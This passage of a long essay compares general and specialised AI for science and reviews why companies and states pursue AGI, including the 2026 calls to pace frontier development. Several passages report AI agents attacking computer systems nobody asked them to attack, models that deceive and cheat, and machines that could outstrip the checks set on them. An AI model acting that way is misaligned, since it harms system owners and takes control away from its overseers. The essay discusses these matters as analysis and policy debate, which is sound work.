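A general system might be cheaper, because one investment could serve every field. The saving would come from experts' time rather than computing. The paper on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has 34 authors, and there are not enough experts to give every scientific question a team like that. AlphaFold used only about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, according to *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

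Knowledge can also transfer between fields. AlphaFold is an example, since Jumper and colleagues adapted methods that others had developed for language and computer vision. People made that connection, but supporters of AGI hope that a machine with knowledge of every field would make many more. Transfer doesn't always require complete generality. Microsoft's Aurora, described in *Nature* in 2025, is much broader than AlphaFold but cannot do chemistry. Its makers trained it on many kinds of weather and climate data, then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms.

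The best argument for a general system is that research involves more than prediction. AlphaFold can't decide which protein is worth studying, notice that an experiment has gone wrong or give up on a bad idea. Specialised programs for each of these jobs would have to share much of their knowledge about the project, and at some point it may be simpler to build one system with all of that knowledge.

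A general model can also use specialised tools. In 2025 James Zou's group at Stanford described a team of AI agents, all running on the general model GPT-4o, that chose AlphaFold and two other programs to design small antibodies against new variants of the coronavirus. Laboratory tests of 92 designs found two with improved binding to recent variants. This is an argument both for having a general system and for continuing to build specialised tools like AlphaFold, because GPT-4o could not have predicted the structures as well by itself.

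### How general and specialised systems compare

General models have overtaken some specialised ones in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics scored 28 points out of 42. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 a version of Google's general model, Gemini, worked from the problems in ordinary English and scored 35 within the contest's time limit. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the problems were different each year and Google had given Gemini extra training on mathematical reasoning.

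Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, from 2022, was a specialised system that searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The best general method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices needed 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found one that needs 47, but it works only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses general language models to suggest changes to a program and automatic tests to score them. It found a method that needs 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve can work on any problem with a suitable test. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 problems in mathematics, and it improved on the best known answer for about a fifth of them.

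Specialisation helped in chemistry. The nonprofit FutureHouse reported in 2025 that ether0, a model it had trained on about 640,000 chemistry problems, designed molecules better than leading general models and human experts. General models have improved a lot since then, so the ranking may have changed. FutureHouse also made ether0 by giving a general language model further training in chemistry.

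These comparisons suggest that generality helps most where the knowledge is already written down and a computer can check the answer. They give less reason to expect it to help in fields that depend on measurements somebody still has to make. They also show that there are options between AlphaFold and AGI, such as training a general model for one job or letting it run a specialised program. Three detailed proposals aim to use such options to get most of the benefits of AGI without building it.

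### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made one such proposal a month before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a task, and argued that people were wrong to imagine a single mind with goals of its own. The range of services would provide the generality that people expected from AGI, or, as his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019) put it, "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". He argued that research and development is also a set of tasks, so machines could gradually take over developing new services.

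Suppose a chemist wants to predict which paints will survive seawater, and no tool for this exists. She describes the problem to a service that develops tools. One system collects published measurements, another trains a predictor, and a third searches for cases in which the predictor fails. The systems stop once the chemist has her tool. Together they are as general as the range of tools they can develop, but none of them needs a goal that lasts beyond its task.

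Drexler thought such services could carry out any kind of research, including AI research, and that they were the most direct route to an intelligence explosion. Services would help engineers build better services, and no system would have to modify itself, whereas Good had imagined a machine designing its own successor. People could set the goals and monitor the results without taking part in every step, so they would not slow basic research much.

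An early response, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), came from someone who had discussed the idea with Drexler for several months and still doubted many of his conclusions. In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen had already made what is probably the best-known objection to such schemes, arguing that agents, systems that act by themselves to reach a goal, will outcompete tools. An agent can act at once instead of waiting for a person to read its advice and act on it. It can also learn faster, because it can choose what to try next. On this view, a company that uses only tools will lose to one that uses agents, regardless of which approach either company prefers.

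Drexler replied that competition gives people little reason to hand their strategic decisions to machines. This is plausible for a decision such as whether to build a factory, when people can easily spend an hour thinking, but much less plausible for the thousands of small decisions in a research project. He also admitted that AI services could make it easier to build dangerous agents.

In 2023 he conceded that a single language model could now translate, write code and answer medical questions, jobs he had expected separate systems to do. He also thought these models made general agents easier to build than he had assumed, and that people would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable than a well-organised group of systems with limited tasks.

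### Aguirre's tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, does not expect specialised tools to prevail over general systems unaided, so he wants governments to intervene. He takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one thing, while a system that answers questions on any subject may be general and intelligent but responds only when asked. Aguirre would allow machines with one or two of these properties, under stricter rules as they become more powerful, and prohibit those that have all three at or above the level of human experts.

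His main method is to limit computing. No company could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train and run a model for any output, more than any existing system had used as of March 2025. A second limit of 10²⁰ operations per second would keep models from running too fast. Developers of systems with all three properties would also be liable for any harm, even if nobody could prove they had been careless.

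Aguirre thinks scientists could get nearly everything they want within these limits. "To do better nuclear physics, we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", he writes, because there are nuclear physicists already. A developer might spend half the permitted computing power on general training and half on making the model superhuman in one field. People would combine such models with ordinary software in ways they could inspect.

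Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer with specialised tools, and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks that if people wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still get the benefits. This is true only if the wait is short. At the rate of 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom uses, about 620 million people would die in ten years. Some of them might have died even with AGI, and the tools might save others, but waiting could still lead to a very large number of avoidable deaths if AGI would cure most diseases quickly. Aguirre's case therefore depends on the risk of disaster also being large, and on how much slower the tools would be, which nobody has measured.

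The proposal is also hard to enforce. If Genewein and colleagues are right that better algorithms each year triple what the same hardware can do, then after five years a model trained at the computing limit would match one trained today with 243 times that much computing. Aguirre accepts that the limits would become harder to maintain, but says they would at least gain time. More damagingly, he concedes in a note that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system "that can't be easily turned autonomous". He suggests training models that plan only a short way ahead, or that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make a model less useful for research, since planning experiments largely means deciding what to do.

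### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped create modern neural networks, has tried to solve that problem by separating understanding from action. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but has no goals. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and the other would use all of them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to work on the idea.

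Scientist AI would help with research by suggesting informative experiments. An experiment is informative if its result is likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right:

expected information gain = uncertainty before − average uncertainty after

Suppose a baker thinks a cold kitchen and dead yeast are equally likely explanations for her flat bread, so her uncertainty is 1 bit. If the kitchen is to blame, warming the dough has a 90% chance of making it rise, but if the yeast is dead, the chance is only 10%. Whether or not the dough rises, one explanation will then have a probability of 90% and the other 10%. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. Using a different bowl would provide no information if both explanations predict the same result.

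Scientist AI would make this calculation for many theories and possible experiments. People would carry out the best experiments and add the results to its data, and the cycle would begin again. Another copy would estimate whether an experiment might do harm, so that people could reject dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system to check the actions of AI agents that others have built.

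Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to keep goals from emerging. The system would start each question without any memory of the last. People could ask it to predict what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, so that it could gain nothing by using the answer to influence them. It would also give shorter theories a higher initial probability. Each extra bit halves that probability, so a hidden plan that took ten bits to describe would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. This last argument assumes that the training works as intended. Bengio and colleagues say that the threat needs more research, and their paper presents a plan, not a working system.

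Someone could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a user could ask it how to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. They recommend a similar cycle for science, which differs mainly in that a scientist asks it which experiment would be informative and people decide whether to perform that experiment. A laboratory that wanted results sooner could replace those people with robots. Scientist AI would then choose experiments and receive the results with nobody in between, which would remove much of the intended protection.

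Bengio and colleagues expect competition between companies and countries to favour agents, and see global coordination as the only solution. They hope that countries will find it easier to agree on rules if a safer machine can provide many of the benefits. This hope is reasonable if Scientist AI turns out to be nearly as useful as an agent, but it may not be if agents are much more useful.

Scientist AI would be as general as the systems that OpenAI and Google DeepMind want to build. It could count as AGI under a definition based only on cognitive abilities, but OpenAI's definition requires a "highly autonomous" system. Bengio and Aguirre worry much less about generality than about combining it with autonomy. They accept most of the scientific case for general machines, but dispute that such machines must also act for themselves.

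### Whether AGI is a good goal for research

Borhane Blili-Hamelin, of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, thinks AGI is a poor goal even if people could control it. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, he and two colleagues argue that every definition of AGI involves a choice about what is valuable. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that, to count as AGI, a machine should have to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, while a 2023 Google DeepMind definition leaves out physical tasks. Leaving them out affects which machines people build, and a biologist who works at a laboratory bench might have included them.

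In 2025 a larger group, again led by Blili-Hamelin, identified six "traps" that the pursuit of AGI makes worse. They include an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term but want different things. The term also encourages bad science, because vague claims, such as that a model has "imagination", are hard to refute, and it makes political choices look neutral. In a "goal lottery", money or luck determines what researchers work on, as when they compete for high scores on tests that are poor measures of a system's usefulness. In "normalized exclusion", the few companies that can afford enough computers set the goals, with little say for experts in other fields or for the people the technology affects.

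The remaining trap, "generality debt", is the most serious for anyone who wants better science. Developers fall into it when they promise a system that can do anything and so put off deciding what it should do. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists eight meanings of "generality", including handling many kinds of data and doing tasks that were not in the training, and a system could improve in one sense but not another. Engineers also normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, which they cannot do if it is meant for all conditions. By contrast, AlphaFold's makers said what it would predict and CASP measured its error in ångströms, so any failure would have been public.

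Blili-Hamelin and his colleagues want researchers to set many specific goals, spread computing power more evenly across those goals, and include more people in choosing them. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest benefiting people. That goal is even vaguer than AGI, but it does direct attention to what the machines are for.

Defenders of AGI reply that a better definition would avoid the traps. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI, like the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, so that people could discuss the risks of each level separately. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* concedes that better definitions might solve some of the problems, but its main reply is that people like AGI as a goal because it unites the whole field, and a single goal leaves less room for many specific ones. The word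 also has such a hold on the public that careful definitions may do little to reduce the hype.

AlphaFold complicates both sides' arguments. A company founded to build AGI produced it, so pursuing AGI did not prevent excellent, specialised science. That goal may even have attracted the people and money that made AlphaFold possible. But the AlphaFold team succeeded by working on a narrow problem with a clear test, which is what Blili-Hamelin and his colleagues recommend.

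## Profit, rivalry and safety as reasons to build AGI, 2021 to 2026

The hope of faster science can't fully explain what companies now spend on general models, because specialised tools such as AlphaFold can do excellent science far more cheaply. Meta, the owner of Facebook, expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, largely for AI, according to Lichtenberg's *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026). The people behind such spending expect large profits, and some also fear what a rival would do with AGI. The founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that careful people should build the technology because others will build it anyway.

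### The wage bill as a market

In April 2025 Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Erdil and Barnett had just argued that automating ordinary jobs would be worth more than automating research. To show how much automating all work could be worth, they wrote that workers are paid about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide.

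A machine that could do any job could in principle compete for all of that money. A company that captured 1% of it would take in $600 billion a year, so even a one-in-ten chance of that might justify spending tens of billions. This gives investors a reason to prefer a general machine to a tool like AlphaFold, because nearly every employer has work it would like to do more cheaply, while few businesses need protein structures.

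However, competition can force the maker of a machine to charge much less than the wage of the worker it replaces. Suppose a machine does the job of a clerk who earns $50,000 a year, and costs $2,000 a year to run. A company with no competitors could charge almost $50,000 for it. If five companies sell similar machines, they will undercut one another until the price is close to $2,000, and most of the gain will go to employers and their customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The wage bill is therefore a poor forecast of any AI company's profits, but it explains why each company wants a longer lead over the others.

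Investors were still betting on these profits in late 2026. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November, the largest such sale on record. The Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) reports that big profits were still far off for many AI companies. Jim Masturzo, an investment manager, told the newspaper that the companies' valuations were "stretched" but that this did not necessarily mean a bubble was about to burst. After the Democrats won the November midterm elections, the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% in a day, which NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* attributes to fears of tighter scrutiny and slower building.

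AI companies also hope to earn money from discoveries. In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described licences, intellectual-property agreements and prices based on results as ways to share in their value, according to Buntz in *Sam Altman says a machine for scientific discovery is closer*. Anthropic has started its own drug-discovery programmes. But the economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers. Drug companies can capture more because patents protect their products for years, but theorems cannot be patented. A company that wanted only profit would probably automate office work first, then drug discovery, and leave pure mathematics to people unless automating it was good publicity.

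Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected the plan to replace workers, at least in public. In a letter of July 2025 he wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards "automating all valuable work", after which people would live on "a dole of its output". Meta, he said, would instead give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help with their own goals. He expected superintelligence to speed up general progress, but thought giving people their own superintelligence might matter even more.

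The contrast suits Meta, which earns most of its money by showing ads to individuals, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell a great deal to businesses. But the contrast is also hard to maintain technically. If an assistant can do everything its user's job requires, the user's employer can buy the same assistant and replace the user. Even if Zuckerberg chose not to sell it for that purpose, a competitor might.

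### Rivalry between states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national race in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He extended past trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies, which would automate AI research and might produce a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. Aschenbrenner argued that whoever controlled the resulting superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, so he wanted the United States and its allies to build it well before China. He urged AI laboratories to guard their work against Chinese spies and expected the American government to take charge of the project.

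Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly for the sake of safety, since a country that is two years ahead can spend some of that time on safety, while one that is two months ahead may not dare to. He also had money at stake, having recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), however, Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, argued that a state which saw a rival about to gain control of superintelligence would be likely to sabotage the project, for instance by attacking its data centres. A race might then lead to conflict before anyone won it.

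By 2026 the American government was treating AI as a race. President Donald Trump told reporters in September that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to slow down to his view of AI as a contest with China. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has a commercial interest in the race because it sells AI chips, told Congress in December that winning was essential to national security, prosperity and the spread of American values.

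The Genesis Mission is the most direct link between this rivalry and automated research. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and robotic laboratories into one platform, where AI agents could test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem. It had already announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory. In December, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to take part in the mission.

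The department's target is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. That requires growth of about 7% a year, whereas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had been falling by more than 5% a year. The target is therefore either very ambitious or based on a different measure, such as the number of results per scientist. The order calls for AI models trained on scientific data and for agents that use them, but not for AGI. A government can thus pursue faster science for national advantage without committing itself to building AGI.

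Chinese developers also want AGI, and their stated reasons are much like those of Americans. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2023 that curiosity was his main motive, and in 2024 he said that China could not keep following others forever. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary goal, and that it might affect or even replace half of the world's economic output. Later that year he predicted superintelligent machines that would solve problems in medicine, materials and energy. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 deals mainly with spreading AI through industry, public services and research. Published plans like this one are poor evidence that China's leaders are racing to build a superintelligence, though they may leave out military aims.

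Americans who say that China will build AGI anyway are therefore right about some Chinese companies, but it is less clear that they are right about the Chinese state. Their claim can also be self-fulfilling, because Chinese officials have more reason to join a race each time an American official announces one.

### Anthropic's argument for building it carefully

Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former employees of OpenAI. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recalls that he started out as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases, and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to find them. He soon came to see it as dangerous as well, and wondered whether to work on it at all. His eventual reasons for doing so amount to this argument:

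1. Many organisations can build powerful AI, and some of them will.
2. How dangerous it is depends heavily on how they build it.
3. A careful company at the frontier can make the others more careful.
4. This does more good than the company does harm by speeding up the field.
5. So careful people should build AI at the frontier.

Amodei calls the process in the third premise a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy Anthropic's published safety methods, and they compete with it for staff. When a recruit accepts a job because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Some public evidence also supports the premise. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic promised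 to give independent evaluators about the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. However, that promise concerned oversight and didn't require OpenAI to give up any capabilities.

The fourth premise has the least evidence. Amodei admits that a leading company influences the others more but "also accelerates the field". METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated in late 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much more careful Anthropic has made its competitors, so Amodei's belief that this benefit outweighs the acceleration rests on judgement.

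The first premise can be self-fulfilling. Suppose five groups could build AGI and each would prefer that nobody did. If each expects the other four to go ahead and joins in for that reason, all five build it, and their forecast comes true only because they acted on it. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google, and some of their employees then left to compete with OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's approach draws others into both the race to be safest and the race to build superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

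Anthropic's defenders can reply that its departure would not end the race. Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies would continue, and some of Anthropic's engineers would probably join them. This is a strong argument against Anthropic quitting alone in 2026, but a weaker defence of founding the company in 2021, when there were fewer competitors and much less money in the field. It is also not an argument against an agreement under which everyone would slow down or stop together, which would be the best solution if the only reason to build AGI were that others will.

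Amodei says this is not the only reason. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits he expects and partly because he thinks people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Whether the machine will do what its makers intend

The profit, rivalry and safety motives all assume that someone will control the machine. A company can't sell the labour of a machine that won't follow instructions, and a government gains nothing by building a superintelligence it can't control. A careful developer's good intentions also help only if the machine acts on them.

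In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and other companies, including Anthropic, reported similar but less serious incidents. This required no malice, because the agents were pursuing success at a task by means their developers had not intended, as EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic had. The incidents show that developers cannot yet assume their systems will obey them, though obedience may still be possible, since the companies had made avoidable mistakes and may learn from them.

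In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) is hopeful that researchers can learn how to control advanced models by studying current ones. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of the time for this purpose was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study why they do it and test remedies. He thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

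Others doubt that the lessons will carry over to much more capable machines. In *AGI: The tragic irony and the wrong priority* (2026), the philosopher Jonathan Rowson sees no compelling case that alignment, the work of making AI act on human intentions and values, can keep up with systems that change so fast and are so good at getting round obstacles. He compares AI leaders to people who plan to have ham and eggs but have neither. Even Wang, whose job is to build superintelligence, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of something a thousand times more capable than they are.

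Safety depends largely on whether methods that work on a machine weaker than its supervisors also work on a stronger one. A supervisor can check a weak machine's reasoning and notice when it cheats. Once the machine does better research than the people checking it, they may find a false result as convincing as a true one. Developers can use other machines as checkers or study the model's inner workings for signs of deception, and both may help. But developers could not really test these checks until they had a machine that could get past all of them.

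### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

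The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and they disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", as quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

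Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether the AI race has this form depends on how dangerous hurrying is. Suppose a developer values winning at 100, a rival's victory at 20 and a disaster at 0. If both hurry or both slow down, each has an even chance of winning. The risks below are invented to show how the answer can change.

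| Developer | Rival | Moderate risk of disaster | Developer's average result | High risk of disaster | Developer's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slows | slows | 5% | 57 | 5% | 57 |
| hurries | slows | 20% | 80 | 50% | 50 |
| slows | hurries | 20% | 16 | 50% | 10 |
| hurries | hurries | 35% | 39 | 60% | 24 |

With the moderate risks, a developer does better by hurrying whatever its rival does. It gets 80 instead of 57 if the rival slows down, and 39 instead of 16 if the rival hurries. Both therefore hurry and get 39 each, although both would have got 57 by slowing down, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With the high risks, a developer should hurry only if it expects its rival to hurry. If it trusts the rival to slow down, it should slow down too, because it then gets 57 instead of 50.

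In the first case, promises are worthless without penalties, so the companies need an enforced law or treaty. In the second, it may be enough that each can check on the other. People who disagree about slowing down often disagree about these numbers. Someone who thinks that hurrying adds almost no risk, or that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster, will want to hurry in either case.

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up its own development, and the recent incidents would have been far worse with more capable systems. He proposed that every frontier developer admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, according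 to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These restrictions would preserve an American lead while American companies slowed down, but they give Chinese leaders a reason to distrust the plan. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

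On 30 November Amodei added that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model from November to January, or later if its safety work was not ready. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making its successor more capable. He wanted a law requiring such waits to last 60 to 90 days for any model that was a large advance, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Such a wait would interrupt the loop behind an intelligence explosion before a new model starts work on the next one.

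A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such a limit would require a way to measure how much smarter a machine is than people, but researchers have not agreed on how to tell when a machine is as smart as a person.

On 22 November, between the two essays, Wang responded to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models would clearly be able to automate all of AI research. AI no longer lacked the intelligence to far surpass people in every field, he wrote, only the specialised know-how, "plumbing and experimentation", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.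 He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely. The criticism is odd coming from Meta's AI chief, given how much Meta was spending, but he does identify the weakness in Anthropic's first premise.

Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or ask the government to make it. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates a treaty with China. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until there are federal safety rules. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, disagrees with people who say China would go ahead anyway. He argues that China has reason to fear the same disaster and that it is too early to give up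 on diplomacy.

Amodei's critics also suspected his motives, because his first essay came two months before Anthropic sold shares. Rules that only rich companies can follow might protect those companies from competition, and warnings about a product's power can advertise it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, but that is weak evidence of a marketing plan. In the same essay he wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, with Claude's help, and shares in several software companies fell. Investors may have cared more about that than about safety. Whatever his motives, outsiders can test his promise by checking whether the training starts late and what Anthropic does with the time.

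### Belief and power

Some critics think ideology explains the pursuit of AGI better than profit or safety does. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit to a group of beliefs they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements look forward to superhuman machines, or to people transcending their biology or spreading through space. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

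Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas from the eugenicists of the early 20th century, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. As one link, they cite the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. They also show that the movements share members and wealthy donors, several of whom funded AGI companies. In their view, the promise of a utopia lets those companies exploit workers, concentrate power and release systems that nobody can test properly, because nobody has said what they are for. They recommend building well-defined systems instead.

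The history is partly right. Vinge, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom did influence the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, and I. J. Good saw specially bred geniuses as a fallback in case his ultraintelligent machine failed. But money explains Microsoft's investment better than this history does, and the history hardly explains Liang's curiosity. The bundle also includes people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants a ban on superintelligence, and effective altruists have funded much of the research into its dangers. In 2023 the transhumanist James Hughes and the computer scientist Eli Sennesh objected that an early version of the thesis treated very different movements as one conspiracy and left out left-wing transhumanists.

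An idea's origins also can't show that it is false. If a eugenicist had been the first to say that machines could do research, people would still have to examine the machines to find out whether he was right. But an idea's origins can be a reason to check for assumptions that people inherited without noticing, such as that intelligence is a single quantity and that whoever has more of it should make the decisions. The claim that AGI concentrates power doesn't depend on the idea's origins, and it is the stronger half of the paper.

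In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that the term "AGI" is too vague to describe any real technology and is mainly used to excuse people from dealing with present problems. They cite Eric Schmidt, who said that people need not worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also argue that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so the promises influenced legislators less than Hanna and Bender feared.

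They described chatbots as programs good only at predicting words, and treated autonomous science as a fantasy. That now looks mistaken, because predicting words turned out to be a good basis for many other abilities, including some that matter in research. But their political argument doesn't depend on AGI failing. If AGI works, a company that owns it will have more power than one that only promises it, and politicians can use it as an excuse just as easily as they can use the promise of it.

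Rowson writes that, except perhaps in medicine, it is unclear which of the world's major problems come from too little intelligence rather than from greed, bad incentives or war. This is a good objection to the claim that AGI would solve everything, but it is less convincing against research automation, since cheaper clean energy or a better vaccine can make a problem easier to solve even if people stay just as greedy.

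### What researchers and the public want

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers, most of them academics. Of these, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. But 70% disagreed that researchers should halt work aimed at AGI until they could fully control it.

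These results are compatible, since a person can think AGI is a poor goal without wanting to forbid it. The wording of the first question also favored one answer, because few people would say they don't want an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current AI systems was unlikely to produce AGI. Some of these respondents may have opposed a halt because they did not expect anything dangerous soon, and they could have changed their minds after seeing the models of 2026.

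AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. It asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Their answers were almost evenly divided:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| The current speed | 26.9% |
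| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

More of the researchers surveyed wanted faster progress than slower, although the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Elsewhere in the survey, their forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast was an even chance by 2047. When it asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the researchers had probably not thought hard about at least one of the questions.

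The public seems more cautious. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, which is a reason to read its questions carefully. The 64% also combines people who oppose superhuman AI altogether with people who want proof of safety first and may be looking forward to AGI.

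A Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by NDTV in November 2026 found that 73% of Americans thought technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society, and that 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to workers. Neither figure measures whether people want AGI, because someone can distrust the companies and fear losing their job but still hope AGI will cure diseases. But Häggström's condition, that a solid majority of the world's population consent before anyone builds superintelligence, is clearly far from being met. Most polls cover a single country, and the most relevant US finding is that most people want proof of safety first.

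## The forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade, 2024 to 2026

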